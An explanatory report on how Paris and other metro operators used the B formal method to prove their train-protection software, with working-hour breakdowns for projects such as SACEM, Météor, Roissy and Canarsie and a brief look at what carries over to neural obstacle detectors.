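# Proof-based driverless metros: how the safety work was divided, and what carries over to systems with neural components

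## How driverless metros are controlled and what was proved about them

A driverless metro is an urban railway whose trains carry passengers with no staff on board. Computers on the trains and beside the track drive the trains and keep them from colliding. Automatic metros date from 1981, and by the end of 2023 sixty cities had at least one fully automated line, according to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), a survey by the International Association of Public Transport (UITP). In 1998 Paris opened such a line with software developed in a new way. The developers specified mathematically what the safety-critical programs must do, then proved mathematically that the code does it.

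### One control cycle

Older signalling divides a line into fixed blocks and detects a train by the electric circuit that its wheels close between the rails. Only one train may occupy a block at a time, so a train that has barely entered a long block keeps the next one out of the whole block. Communications-based train control, or CBTC, locates trains more precisely. The Siemens engineer Daniel Dollé (2007) explains in the trade magazine *Le Rail* that each train measures its own position and reports it continuously, and safety computers on board and at the trackside act on the reports. Modern lines send the reports by radio; line 14 in Paris originally used an induction loop laid in the track.

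Suppose train A is following train B. Train B works out its position using sensors that measure how far it has travelled (odometry) and sends it to the zone controller, the trackside computer in charge of that stretch of line. The zone controller updates its map of the trains, computes how far A may go, and sends A this limit, called its movement authority. In the simplest case, the limit is the rear of B. A's onboard computer then calculates a speed profile, which gives, for each point ahead, the maximum speed from which the train can still stop in time. If A is going faster than the profile allows, the computer applies the emergency brake. The cycle then repeats with newer positions.

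The smallest permitted gap between two trains is therefore the braking distance plus a safety margin. This protected stretch moves with the train, which is why the method is called "moving block". On line 14, trains now run as little as 85 seconds apart, according to Siemens Mobility's *Metro line 14 in Paris*.

Some steps in this cycle could cause an accident if they went wrong, and others could only cause a delay. Engineers call the dangerous ones vital functions and separate them from the rest early in the design. For its vital software Siemens used the B method, in which developers write a program first as a model in the language of set theory and then refine it step by step into code, proving each step. Dollé's slides *B in Large-Scale Projects* (2007) go through the cycle and mark which steps are vital and which the company developed in B:

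| Step | Vital | Developed in B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors supply raw measurements | yes | no |
| Train computer works out its position | yes | yes |
| Radio carries the messages | no | no |
| Zone controller updates its map of trains | yes | yes |
| Zone controller computes the movement authority | yes | yes |
| Train computer calculates the speed profile | yes | yes |
| Train computer checks the actual speed | yes | yes |
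| Train computer commands the emergency brake | yes | yes |
| Train computer commands the motor and service brake | no | no |

The program that drives the train, listed in the bottom row, is not vital. If it accelerates where it should coast, the speed check triggers the emergency brake, causing an uncomfortable stop. Railway engineers call the driving function automatic train operation and the function that enforces the limits automatic train protection. The radio presumably counts as non-vital for a similar reason, since the vital computers at either end can check what arrives, so a lost or garbled message delays trains but doesn't endanger them.

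The top row shows where the proof begins. Raw sensor readings are vital, but no theorem covers them, and the proved software uses them as given. Dollé lists a few other vital pieces that Siemens wrote outside B: low-level input and output, the configuration files for the particular line, and the endless main loop that calls everything else.

### Grades of automation and SIL 4

Train automation has four grades. In the first, a driver controls the train and the equipment at most enforces limits. In the second, the train drives itself between stations while a driver stays in the cab. In the third, an attendant somewhere on the train replaces the driver. The fourth, GoA4, requires no staff on board. *Metro*, a page by the Paris region's transport authority, Île-de-France Mobilités, lists lines 1, 4 and 14 as fully automatic and lines 3bis, 7bis and 10 as not automatic. On the other lines, the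 train drives itself, and a driver opens and closes the doors and takes over when something goes wrong.

The vital core of the cycle is much the same at every grade of automation that uses CBTC, because a zone controller has to track where the trains are whether or not they have drivers. This is why a history of proved metro software can include a line with drivers, and why the presence of a driver is little indication of how hard the proof was.

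Railway standards also grade the functions themselves by safety integrity level, the strictest being SIL 4. For the CBTC system of New York's Canarsie line, Dollé puts the tolerable rate of dangerous failure at this level below 10⁻⁹ per hour, or less than one in a billion hours of running. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can confirm such a rate just by running the system.

A rate of this kind suits hardware, which fails at random, and Dollé's figure concerns errors of execution, which a special processor technique detects while the train runs. A programming mistake, however, is present from the first day and appears every time the triggering situation comes up. Standards therefore deal with software mostly by prescribing how people must develop it. The European standard EN 50128, first issued in 2001, includes formal methods (the general name for mathematical specification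 and proof of software) among its techniques for the highest levels. The literature is not entirely clear on how strongly the standard calls for them. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) describes them as mandatory in one place and strongly recommended in another.

Bonvoisin wrote *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* (2016) as head of a safety engineering division at RATP, the public company that runs the Paris metro. By his account, the standard highly recommends formal methods at SIL 3 and SIL 4 but still accepts a process that relies entirely on tests. SIL 4 certification alone therefore does not show that anyone proved the software. He also reports that European competition rules kept RATP from simply requiring B in its tenders, so it asked for B or another method of equivalent "proving capacity", which the bidder would have to demonstrate.

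### What it means to prove a program

Dollé gives a toy example that is worth working through. The requirement, in ordinary words, is that a train inside a forbidden zone must trigger its emergency brake. To state it in B, one treats the train and the zone as sets of points along the track:

train ∩ zone ≠ ∅ ⇔ emergency brake = TRUE

The specification requires the brake to be on if, and only if, the train and the zone have at least one point in common. It leaves open how a computer should work this out.

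A computer handles numbers more easily than sets, so the program describes the train as the interval from *a* to *b* and the zone as the interval from *c* to *d*, and handles the possible cases in seven branches. In the second branch, *b* ≤ *c*, so the train has not reached the zone and the brake stays off. Proving the program correct requires proving one statement per branch, that its answer agrees with the specification for all values of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* that lead there. An eighth statement covers the case where no branch applies. A software tool generates these statements, called proof obligations, and a prover or an engineer has to prove every one.

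The second obligation cannot be proved because the second branch is wrong as printed. If the train occupies the interval from 100 to 200 and the zone occupies the interval from 200 to 300, point 200 belongs to both, so the specification requires braking, but the program leaves the brake off. The condition should have been *b* < *c*. Dollé prints this branch in bold and leaves its proof "as an exercise" to the reader, so he may well have planted the mistake. Attempting the proof exposes the error at once because the obligation covers all cases, whereas testing exposes it only if someone tries a case in which *b* and *c* are equal.

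The proof in this example shows only that the program matches its specification. If the engineers had specified the wrong forbidden zone, the proof would still have succeeded. Ter Beek and colleagues describe the same limitation in the zone controller of Urbalis 400, a CBTC product of the French manufacturer Alstom. Development in B ensured that the software conformed to its specification, but it could not guarantee that the specified algorithm achieved the safety goals of the whole system. Engineers therefore built further models that connected the trains' actual positions to the protective envelopes the software calculates around them.

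The developers proved that the code for the vital functions matches its specification, not that the metro is safe. Whether trains stay apart also depends on the specification, the sensors, the track data and many facts about the railway.

### From RER A to line 4

The Paris network first used proof on a line with drivers. SACEM is a system that supervises the speed of trains on the suburban line RER A. It entered service in 1989 according to ter Beek and colleagues, or in 1988 according to Valancogne (2012), who credits it with raising the line's capacity by almost 20%. Its software was the first safety-critical software on board the network's trains. Engineers wrote the software conventionally and tested it. Experts then checked it with proofs done largely by hand and found unsafe errors that testing had missed. One of the experts on the project was Jean-Raymond Abrial, the inventor of the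 B method.

RATP concluded that proof should be part of development from the start. According to Bonvoisin, it began funding Atelier B, an industrial tool set for the B method, in 1993. In 1995 it required its supplier Matra Transport International, later part of Siemens, to use B for train protection on a new driverless line, Météor. The line, now called line 14, opened on 15 October 1998. Dollé calls it the first industrial use of B. Bonvoisin reports that the software needed no modification between the opening and 2016. This claim comes from RATP, which had championed the method and is hardly neutral, but as the operator it was well placed to know about any change.

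The Canarsie line in New York followed in 2006. Siemens fitted CBTC to an existing line of 17 km and 24 stations that runs day and night, and the line kept its drivers. According to one of Dollé's slides, its control system is more complex than Météor's. Equipped and unequipped trains shared the track, and the computers had to calculate speed and energy continuously, whereas Météor's could look values up in tables prepared beforehand. A smaller driverless system, the shuttle at Roissy airport near Paris, opened on 4 April 2007. CLEARSY, which maintains Atelier B, wrote the shuttle's trackside safety software in B as a subcontractor to Siemens, and describes the work in *Development of SIL4 safety software for the fixed automatisms*.

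RATP then converted existing Paris lines to driverless operation, line 1 in 2012 and line 4 by January 2024, the second at a cost of €480 million, as Railway Gazette reports. Line 4 carries 700,000 passengers a day, and trains with and without drivers ran together on it during the conversion. Its control system was developed from the one on line 14, according to a short paper by the computer scientist Michael Leuschel in Warren and Liu's *Programming with High-Level Abstractions* (2022).

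Line 14 no longer seems to run on its original software. In June 2024 Siemens Mobility (2024) announced that it had replaced the 26-year-old Météor system with its current product, Trainguard MT. Two days later CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) said that the software first developed with B "continues to guarantee" the line's safety. Siemens's account deserves more trust, because Siemens did the work and dates the changeover to 26 February 2024. CLEARSY's statement is true in a looser sense, because Siemens develops Trainguard's vital software in B too. But the original program's often-quoted record has ended, after about 25 years.

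### How widely B-based control runs today

Two product families, Alstom's Urbalis and Siemens' Trainguard, account for most of the B software in service. CLEARSY's *Safety railway engineering and products* (2025) names both. Ter Beek and colleagues report over 100 lines worldwide for Urbalis 400. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a survey of the case for formal verification, also reports more than 100 lines for a popular signalling system built with B, though both figures may well come from the same source. Siemens Mobility counted 96 metro lines with its CBTC products in 2024.

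The companies' figures add up to roughly 200 lines, or nearly a quarter of the 831 metro lines that UITP counted worldwide at the end of 2023. That share is only a rough estimate, since Siemens' number covers its whole CBTC range and the companies may not count lines as UITP does. Many of the 200 must have drivers, because only 14% of the world's metro lines, about 116 from all suppliers, were fully automated in 2023.

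CLEARSY's *Two decades of industrial exploitation of the B formal method* (2022) claims that B guarantees emergency braking on more than 30% of the world's automatic metros. The company sells the tool and gives no list of lines, but the figure is believable compared with the others. It implies that a large share of driverless metros may run without B. Some of these have proofs of another kind. On several Paris lines, RATP or its suppliers applied proof tools to software that the suppliers had developed by other methods. Driverless trains were running in 1981, about a decade before B existed.

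### Neural components

A driver watches the track ahead, which no step of the control cycle does. Driverless metros can mostly do without this because platform doors and closed tracks keep people away from the trains. Open lines lack this protection, so a driverless train there needs a device that can detect a person or a fallen tree on the rails. The obvious candidate is a camera connected to a neural network.

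A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. To train one to detect obstacles, developers give it pictures of track with and without them, and a training procedure changes the numbers until the network's outputs fit these examples. Nobody writes the rule the finished network uses to distinguish a person from a shadow. A neural component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from data in this way, and the rest of the train may be entirely conventional. Researchers already apply formal models to such trains, as in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control to Validate AI-Based Train Systems* (2024).

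The metros' engineers developed their practices for programs that people write as rules. Platform doors keep passengers off the track whatever kind of program drives the train. But a proof that code matches its specification requires a specification, and "there is a person on the track" is much harder to define in terms of pixels than an overlap between two intervals. The engineers also relied on the choice of vital functions, tests, checks on track data and protection against hardware faults, and it is less clear which of these depended on properties that learned systems lack.

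## How the working hours were divided

The hours engineers spent on each of these practices give some idea of what the metros' safety depended on. Few labour figures survive, and they measure different things. The most complete are for SACEM, the RER A system that engineers proved only after writing it. Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993) obtained them in April 1992 from RATP and the lead contractor, GEC Alsthom, for *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods*.

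Among projects that used B from the start, the Roissy shuttle has a percentage breakdown and the Canarsie line has a list of person-months. Météor has only an estimate of the time spent on interactive proofs, which an engineer had to guide because the automatic prover could not find them. In the table, the abstract model is the complete formal specification, and the concrete model is the refined version that a tool can translate into code.

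| Project | What the figure counts | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| SACEM | Whole project | 170,000 hours for the prototype, 145,000 for the commercial system | Reported by the makers |
| SACEM | Formal methods work | 120,000 hours | Reported by the makers |
| SACEM | Validation only | Formal proof 32.4%, functional tests 25.9%, respecification 21.6%, module tests 20.1% | Reported by the makers |
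| Météor | Interactive proof | 7.1 person-months | Calculated from the number of proofs |
| Roissy | Vital software of the trackside control units | Abstract model 55%, concrete model 24%, finalisation 8%, management 8%, warm-up 5% | Developers' slides |
| Roissy | Interactive proof | 4.6 person-months | Calculated from the number of proofs |
| Canarsie | Vital software | Formalising requirements 28 person-months, refinement 9, proof 9, functional tests 9 | Second-hand |

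### SACEM: thirteen hours a line

SACEM's engineers wrote down what must be true before and after each procedure in the program runs, then proved that the code leads from the first condition to the second. Alsthom's respondent called this technique, Hoare's method, "very cumbersome". It also left the makers with three sets of proved software and no assurance that the three were consistent. A team of ten, some of them from RATP and the national railway SNCF, therefore wrote a new specification in B and refined it, adding detail in steps, until it matched the conditions derived from the code.

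This formal work took 120,000 hours for about 9,000 lines of verified code, or about 13 hours a line. The total time spent on validation is less certain. According to Craigen and colleagues, verification and validation took 1.5 times as much effort as design, which would be about 189,000 of the project's 315,000 hours. Proof and respecification made up 54% of validation in the table, so if they account for the 120,000 hours, the total was about 222,000. This higher figure may include RATP and SNCF staff whose time the makers did not record. Both estimates exceed a hundred person-years.

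The makers did not reduce their testing effort, which still made up 46% of the validation effort. RATP then spent about 18 months on its own study of the system before approving it. This delayed the opening by a year, according to *B* (Pelhate, 2001), a set of slides by the head of RATP's safety software workshop. RATP had reason to accept the delay, because the shorter interval between trains meant it did not have to build another line.

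Like RATP, Alsthom's respondent concluded that refining the specification during development would be more efficient. The later B projects therefore did not have to reconstruct a specification for existing code.

### Half the work went into the abstract model

The percentages for Roissy come from *Using B as a High Level Programming Language in an Industrial Project*, the slides of a 2005 conference talk. The abstract model took 55% of the manpower, more than twice as much as the concrete model.

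The same slide breaks the two models down further, with percentages in brackets. For the abstract model it gives 33% for questions and document analysis, 29% for proof and 9% for inspections. These must be shares of the phase, because they add up to 71%, and the whole phase took only 55% of the manpower. For the concrete model the slide gives 46% for proof. The shares of the total are then:

- Proof took 0.29 × 55% + 0.46 × 24%, or about 27%.
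- Questions and document analysis took 0.33 × 55%, or about 18%.
- Inspections of the abstract model took 0.09 × 55%, or about 5%.

About 16% of the total remains for the abstract model, presumably for writing it. If so, the developers spent slightly more time working out what the specification meant than expressing it in B, even though they had four specification documents totaling 460 pages.

Abrial, the inventor of B, gives a likely reason in *Formal Methods*. Engineers adapted the Roissy requirements from an existing document for the shuttle at Chicago's O'Hare airport, and their changes and additions caused problems that nobody noticed until the developers built the model. Météor had its own requirements document. The 18% may therefore be higher than usual, though a subcontractor such as CLEARSY will always have questions about a specification someone else wrote.

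The Canarsie figures show a similar concentration of work at the start. Mentré (2014) reports, in a message to a system safety mailing list titled *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, that four people spent seven months formalising the software requirements. Three people then spent three months on refinement, three on proof and three on functional tests. Formalisation took 28 of the 55 person-months, or 51%.

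Mentré cites a conference paper by Dollé and his colleague Didier Essamé. Neither the paper's abstract nor Dollé's slides for the talk give person-months, so the figures rest on Mentré's account.

Canarsie's 51% and Roissy's 55% are not directly comparable, because the Roissy figure includes the proof of the abstract model, while Mentré lists Canarsie's proof separately. A fairer comparison leaves out Canarsie's tests and Roissy's management, warm-up and finalisation, and counts proof separately for both. Formalising the requirements, which means working out and writing down what the software should do, was then the largest item in both projects, at about 49% of the remaining work at Roissy and 61% at Canarsie. Refinement took 16% at Roissy and 20% at Canarsie, and proof took 34% and 20%.

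Craigen and colleagues also describe a software design tool built by the British company Praxis, which recorded its hours on timesheets. Praxis wrote a formal specification for most of the tool but programmed it by hand. Requirements and specification took 36% of the effort, and development with unit testing took 50%. In the B projects, by contrast, going from a finished specification to code took a fifth of the work or less, not counting proof. A tool had taken over much of that step. According to Dollé, developers refined Météor's models by hand, whereas on Canarsie a tool derived 75% of the concrete model from the abstract one.

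These proportions deserve more trust than the absolute figures for Canarsie, which look too small. Dollé puts the software at nearly 270,000 lines of B, of which the refinement tool generated more than 100,000. People would have had to write the remaining 150,000 or so in 55 person-months, which is about 130 lines per person per working day, even counting the testers' time. Praxis wrote 16.5 lines of code a day. Lines of B may be quicker to produce, and the Roissy developers copied and pasted parts of their concrete model. But Mentré's figures may also cover only part of the software, for example one of the two main computers.

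Stating exactly what the software had to do took the most working hours in these projects, and it is also the step that a neural obstacle detector makes hardest.

### How long the interactive proofs took

Abrial calculated the figures of 7.1 person-months for Météor and 4.6 for Roissy from an assumed rate of work, not from records of working time. Mentré repeats them among his "cost figures". Abrial assumes that one person completes 15 interactive proofs a day and works 21 days a month. On Météor, 8.1% of 27,800 proofs were interactive, or about 2,250. At 15 a day, these would take 150 days, or 7.1 months. The same calculation gives 4.6 months for Roissy, where 3.3% of 43,610 proofs were interactive.

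The results depend on the assumed rate. At five proofs a day, Météor would have needed 21 person-months. The figures also don't show that engineers became faster at proving between the two projects, since the same rate is assumed for both. Fewer proofs needed an engineer at Roissy, although it had nearly twice as much code. Abrial speaks of "half of the proving time", but by his own numbers it is about two-thirds.

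Interactive proof was also only part of the proof work. If 4.6 person-months were the whole of Roissy's 27%, the project would have taken 17 person-months, which is hard to believe for 158,000 lines of code. The rest of the proof time probably went into running the provers, checking the extra rules that engineers gave them, and above all finding out why an obligation could not be proved. The cause is often a mistake in the model, which the developer then has to correct before redoing the proof. Abrial's method counts only the final, successful proof.

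### Teams and training

SACEM had separate teams for design, implementation and safety. The engineers who verified the procedures took no part in designing them and worked from the detailed specifications and the code. After the project, the supplier, GEC Alsthom, set up an internal course with 21 sessions on railway signalling and one on formal methods. The customer, RATP, also had to train ten people to monitor projects of this kind.

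Dollé's slides show how Siemens organised the work by the time of Canarsie. One team developed the zone controller and another the train controller, each with the support of an expert in B. An expert was someone with one year of experience. Other developers and the experts reviewed each model. A separate safety team validated both teams' work, and its validators compared the models with the written specification and submitted their analyses to an expert.

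A year's experience was enough at Siemens partly because the company had written down what it learned on Météor. Its developers worked from a 200-page B guide and used many purpose-built tools. The two halves of the job, formalising the requirements and refinement, also called for different people. Whoever formalises the requirements has to understand how trains run. Dollé says refinement takes skills that are more about computing than about railways, and the tools largely took over that work.

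### What the figures leave out

The Roissy and Canarsie figures count only work done after the software specification was finished. They leave out the earlier work of analysing the whole railway, deciding which failures could hurt people, and writing the specification. On SACEM, a separate group studied how each part might fail and what would follow, and it often found errors before the proofs revealed them. None of the figures for the B projects includes such studies. Proof at the level of the whole system can also be a separate project. On New York's Flushing line, engineers proved properties of the train control design and recorded every assumption behind them, without producing any code (Mentré, 2014, *Scalability of Formal Methods*).

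The figures also leave out much of the software. Abrial says that the parts written in B made up a third of the program on line 14 and at Roissy. The Roissy percentages cover only the trackside units that drive the trains, and a second computer, the alarm control unit, had another 50,000 lines of safety code. The percentages also date from two years before the opening. CLEARSY later counted 186,000 lines of safety code in what appear to be the same trackside units, compared with 158,000 in the 2005 slides. Unless the lines were counted differently, work continued after the developers had added up their hours.

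Mentré's list for Canarsie has no entry for management or for the safety team, and the safety team's hours do not appear anywhere else. Proof reduced that team's work, though the job was still substantial. The proofs showed that the concrete model conformed to the abstract one, so the team only had to compare the abstract model with the written specification. This meant analysing less than half of the whole.

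The operator then did a second validation at its own expense. *Formal methods for Safety Assessment of Critical Software at RATP* (Dmitrieva, 2014) describes a laboratory that RATP set up in 1990. By 2014 it had 30 staff, half of them engineers and people with doctorates and half technicians. The staff check the safety case that a supplier submits and add analyses wherever they think the supplier's method is weak. RATP's slides list safety studies, functional tests and data validation as part of its process, alongside the manufacturer's tests, verification and validation. Thirty people working for one year is more than six times the labour Mentré lists for Canarsie, though the laboratory also assesses other projects and works for outside customers.

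The B figures don't include hardware or construction either. SACEM's 315,000 hours probably do include hardware, since all of it was new and Alsthom expressly excluded hardware when it gave the hours for a later project. Construction costs far more than the rest. The 55 person-months that Mentré reports for proving the vital software are less than five person-years, which would cost under €1 million even at €200,000 a year, while the conversion of line 4 cost €480 million. Ten times as much proof labour would still have been a minor part of that budget.

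### Whether proof cost more than conventional development

The people who built and bought these systems say that proof did not make them more expensive. In 2001 Pelhate wrote that software written in B cost about as much as software developed and validated conventionally, and was safer and of higher quality. In 2006 Dollé and Essamé wrote that, with the experience Siemens had gained, B was cheaper over the whole process from specification to validation. Even for SACEM, the makers told Craigen and colleagues that they believed formal methods had not raised the cost.

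No published accounts support any of this. Alsthom recorded hours by task from the beginning of SACEM and showed the interviewers summaries, but it asked them to keep the itemised hours confidential. Nobody built the same system both with and without proof, either. The evidence for the claim is therefore indirect, though some of it is fairly good.

Proof replaced all of Siemens's tests of individual program units and some of its tests of how units fit together. On SACEM's proportions, these savings alone would not have offset the work of proof, since module tests took 20% of the validation effort and proof with respecification took 54%. Proof also had to take less effort, and it did once developers wrote the formal specification before the code and used tools to do most of the refinement and proving.

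Siemens's behaviour partly supports the claim. Dollé's slides show that Siemens used B in train control systems for Hong Kong, Mexico, Caracas and San Juan, where RATP was not the customer and could not require it. A company bidding against competitors would probably not have kept a method that made its software much more expensive.

But Siemens did not use B everywhere. Pelhate reports that Siemens's predecessor, Matra, applied the method even to parts that did not affect safety, whereas the non-vital software at Roissy and on the Canarsie line was developed without B. If B had been cheaper in general, Siemens would have had good reason to use it there too. Proof probably saves money mainly where a supplier must demonstrate safety to somebody else, because the supplier would otherwise need expensive testing and analysis. Technical limits may also have contributed, since the Roissy developers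 considered their process suitable for logical software without floating-point arithmetic.

RATP commissioned a study of whether approaches other than proof could demonstrate the same level of safety, and Laprie (2007), in *Safety Demonstration and Software Development*, recommended continuing with formal development. He was asked about safety, not cost. A figure for savings comes from aviation, where Airbus reported in 2019 a 30% gain in productivity from a process that uses formal methods, according to slides from the Collège de France (2021). This is again a manufacturer's assessment of its own process, and it concerns aircraft software.

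The claim also leaves out the investment needed to make the method usable. Valancogne (2012), in *Method B for the specification and realization of proven software*, credits major investments by RATP, SNCF and the transport research institute INRETS. CLEARSY puts the development of Atelier B up to 2022 at more than a hundred person-years, spread over many projects and some uses outside railways. Siemens wrote its own refinement tool, with about 500 rewriting rules. The claim is believable for a company like the one Dollé and Essamé were describing, which already had the tools, the guide and experienced staff. A newcomer to proof would have to fund at least the training and the first mistakes, and would be unwise to base its budget on the claim.

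## Choosing the safety-critical functions and writing their specification

Formalising the requirements took the most hours in these projects, even though the designers had already made the task much smaller by keeping most of the software out of the vital part and allowing only simple kinds of program inside it.

### Two brakes

On the Canarsie line, the vital software, written in B, controlled the emergency brake but not the service brake, which makes the ordinary stops. Driving a train well is more intricate than protecting it, because the driving software has to stop the train at the right spot, keep to the timetable and avoid jolting the passengers, while the protection software only has to determine whether the train may keep moving.

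Lecomte (2024), research and development director at CLEARSY, states in *How to Model System Properties in a Software Formal Model* that driving is not safety-related and needs no formal methods. He says the safeguard's three functions are to locate the train on a map of the track, check its kinetic energy, and trigger the emergency brake when certain logical conditions hold.

The safeguard also has a modest specification, which according to Lecomte is "brake if not authorized to go forward" rather than "avoid collision". A program can work out from its own variables whether it has an authorisation, but a collision also depends on sensors, brakes and other trains, so engineers need separate models of the whole system, as they did for Urbalis 400. The split between the safeguard and the driving program also relies on the emergency brake being able to correct anything the driving program does,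 and on a stopped train being safer than a moving one.

Abrial includes the opening and closing of train and platform doors in the safety-critical part of line 14, along with the running and stopping of trains.

Abrial's estimate that a third of the software was in B fits a more recent example. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) describes a train-protection program with 45,000 lines of B, at the level that a tool translates into code, and 110,000 lines of handwritten code for functions that do not affect safety. B therefore makes up 29% of the total. But for Roissy's trackside units, CLEARSY counts 186,000 lines of safety code and only 30,632 lines of other code, which makes the safety share 86%. CLEARSY probably counted only the application inside the safety computer, while Abrial counted the whole program, so the one-third figure shouldn't be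 read as a rule for any single computer.

### Restrictions on the vital code

On line 14 and at Roissy, the vital software in each subsystem runs as a single task that nothing can interrupt. The task repeats a cycle in which it reads its inputs, calculates its outputs and writes them. Abrial gives the length of this cycle as 350 milliseconds.

Running the software as a single uninterruptible task makes proof much easier, because its steps can occur in only one order. In B, developers state an invariant, a condition that must hold in every reachable state. They then prove that if the invariant holds before an operation, it also holds afterward. This argument fails if another task can change the variables partway through the operation. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, and a proof would have to cover all of them.

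B also requires a proof that every loop ends, which is presumably why Siemens left the endless main loop outside B. The proof doesn't establish how long a cycle takes, so engineers have to check by other means that the calculation finishes in time.

The Roissy developers excluded floating-point arithmetic, which computers usually use to handle fractions. CLEARSY's *Formal methods for Railways* (2020) says that B fully supports whole-number arithmetic, but that floating-point arithmetic beyond trivial cases is "practically not provable". Floating-point numbers have a limited number of digits, so the computer rounds almost every result, and the ordinary laws of algebra fail. In the common 64-bit format, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0 instead of 1.

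The restriction caused little difficulty at Roissy, because the trackside software deals mainly with which blocks are occupied and which routes are set, and its model used integers only for delays. A computer on board a train, however, has to calculate braking. The train-protection specification that Lecomte reproduces avoids fractions and square roots in this calculation by working with squared speeds. If a train brakes at a constant rate *a* over a distance *d*, the square of its speed falls by 2*ad*. For example, a train moving at 20 metres per second towards a limit of 10 metres per second must reduce its squared speed from 400 to 100. If its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second, its squared speed falls by 300 over 150 metres, which is just enough. Over 140 metres it falls by only 280, to 120, so if the limit is that close, the train is already going too fast to meet it and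 the program must brake.

The check needs only multiplication, addition and a comparison. The specification also divides distances by 1024, presumably to rescale integers that represent small fractions of a unit. Integer division drops the remainder, so the designers still have to make sure the rounding errs towards braking.

### Basic machines

The B method provides basic machines so that the vital code can exchange data with the rest of the software. A machine in B is a module with its own variables and operations. Developers normally refine it into code and prove each step. For a basic machine, they write only the specification in B, and a programmer writes the code by hand in an ordinary programming language. When checking code that calls the basic machine, the prover assumes that the handwritten code meets its specification, without any proof that it does.

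For a non-vital routine, the contract should therefore guarantee almost nothing. Suppose a routine reports whether the control centre wants a train to leave a station. Its contract can be as weak as this:

request :∈ BOOL

The result may be TRUE or FALSE, for any reason or none. The vital code could then decide on departure as follows:

depart := bool(request = TRUE ∧ next_block ∉ occupied_blocks)

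The developer has to prove that the train never gets permission to enter an occupied block. The proof succeeds because the second condition prevents departure if the next block is occupied, whatever the request is. If the developer had written "depart := request", the proof would fail, because the contract allows a departure request while the next block is occupied. A bug in the routine can still keep a train at the platform for hours, but it can't make the train run into the one in front.

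Even with the contract, the proof assumes that the handwritten routine returns, that its result has the right type, and that it doesn't overwrite the vital code's variables. Somebody has to check these assumptions by reading and testing the routine.

Vital inputs need stronger contracts. If a sensor reading could mean anything, the only safe program would be one that never let a train move. A sensor's contract therefore has to guarantee something about the track, and engineers have to justify this guarantee with evidence from outside B.

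### From documents to an abstract model

Engineers made many of the design decisions in ordinary language before anyone wrote B. According to *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000), the engineers on Météor began with a functional specification of the whole system and broke it down into one for each type of device: the line controller, the section controllers and the onboard computers. From these they wrote a technical specification of the software requirements, which the developers then modelled in B.

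The Roissy documents were also detailed, setting out the functions, the data passing between them and the processing each function had to carry out. The developers gave the abstract model the same structure, with parts for inputs, blocks, routes, operating modes and outputs. A separate part, the context, held the types and constants that describe the railway. The finished abstract model had about 39,000 lines, or 21% of all the B in the project.

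A mathematical model that keeps the document's structure is easier to compare with it side by side. But it also keeps the document's design decisions, including any bad ones.

### The rule for occupied blocks

One rule from Roissy, printed in *Using B as a High Level Programming Language in an Industrial Project*, shows what the abstract model looks like. It updates the set of blocks that the software treats as occupied:

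occupied_blocks := occupied_blocks ∪ otd ∪ (ctx_b2bd_up ∪ ctx_b2bd_down)⁻¹[obd]

The slides don't define the abbreviations, but the types make most of the meaning clear. *otd* is a set of blocks, presumably those that some equipment reports as occupied. *obd* is a set of detectors, presumably those that currently sense a train. The two names beginning with *ctx* are tables from the context that link blocks to detectors, one for each direction. The expression ending in ⁻¹[obd] reads the tables in reverse to find every block linked to at least one detector in *obd*.

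In words, the software keeps all the blocks it already counted as occupied, then adds those reported directly and those linked to a detector that senses a train.

The developers also stated a safety property that the result must satisfy:

∀ block · (block ∈ t_block ∧ ((ctx_b2bd_up ∪ ctx_b2bd_down)[{block}] ∩ obd ≠ ∅ ∨ block ∈ otd) ⇒ block ∈ occupied_blocks)

The software must count a block as occupied if a detector linked to it senses a train or if the equipment directly reports the block as occupied.

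For example, a track might have blocks 1, 2 and 3 in a row, with detector *p* between blocks 1 and 2 and detector *q* between blocks 2 and 3. If the "up" table links each block to the detector at its upper end, it contains the pairs 1–*p* and 2–*q*, and the "down" table contains 2–*p* and 3–*q*. A train in block 2 has begun to enter block 3 and is passing *q*. Before the update, *occupied_blocks* is {2}, *otd* is empty and *obd* is {*q*}. Blocks 2 and 3 are both linked to *q*, so the update correctly changes *occupied_blocks* to {2, 3}.

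Now suppose the developer forgets the "down" table. The outcome depends on where the mistake is:

| Where "down" is missing | Blocks counted as occupied | Proof of the property |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2 and 3 | succeeds |
| In the operation only | 2 | fails, because block 3 should be included |
| In the operation and the property | 2 | succeeds |

In the last row, the software treats block 3 as free while the front of a train is in it, and the proof still succeeds. Checking the software against the property catches a mistake only if the developer didn't make the same mistake in the property. The check gives more protection when different people write the property and the software, or at least when the two come from different ways of thinking about the problem.

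The property requires the set of occupied blocks to include certain blocks but doesn't exclude others, so a program that marked every block as occupied would satisfy it and stop the line. The operation prevents this by specifying the exact result. But it only adds blocks, so another part of the software has to release them once a train has left. The developers carried their important safety properties up to the operation that runs the whole cycle, so a proof would fail if the software released a block while a detector still sensed the train.

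Météor's rule used more evidence. According to Boulanger and Gallardo, engineers divided the sections covered by track circuits, the electrical detectors of older signalling, into shorter "virtual blocks". In each cycle, the software worked out which blocks could contain a train, using the track circuits, optical barriers, the trains' position messages and the state of the blocks in the previous cycle.

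### Properties and recipes

The Roissy operation is written almost as a procedure for joining given sets. *Other aspects of B*, a chapter from the French publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur, advises against relying on this style. It argues that a formal specification should state properties, not processing steps, if it is to help avoid high-level errors. A procedure copied from the requirements document includes any errors in that document, and the proof then shows only that the code follows the procedure.

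Constructive specifications, which directly assign a value to a variable, make the later work cheaper. Dollé lists them among the reasons why Siemens's automatic refinement tool works. The industry therefore had a commercial reason to write specifications in this style, even though it exposes fewer conceptual mistakes.

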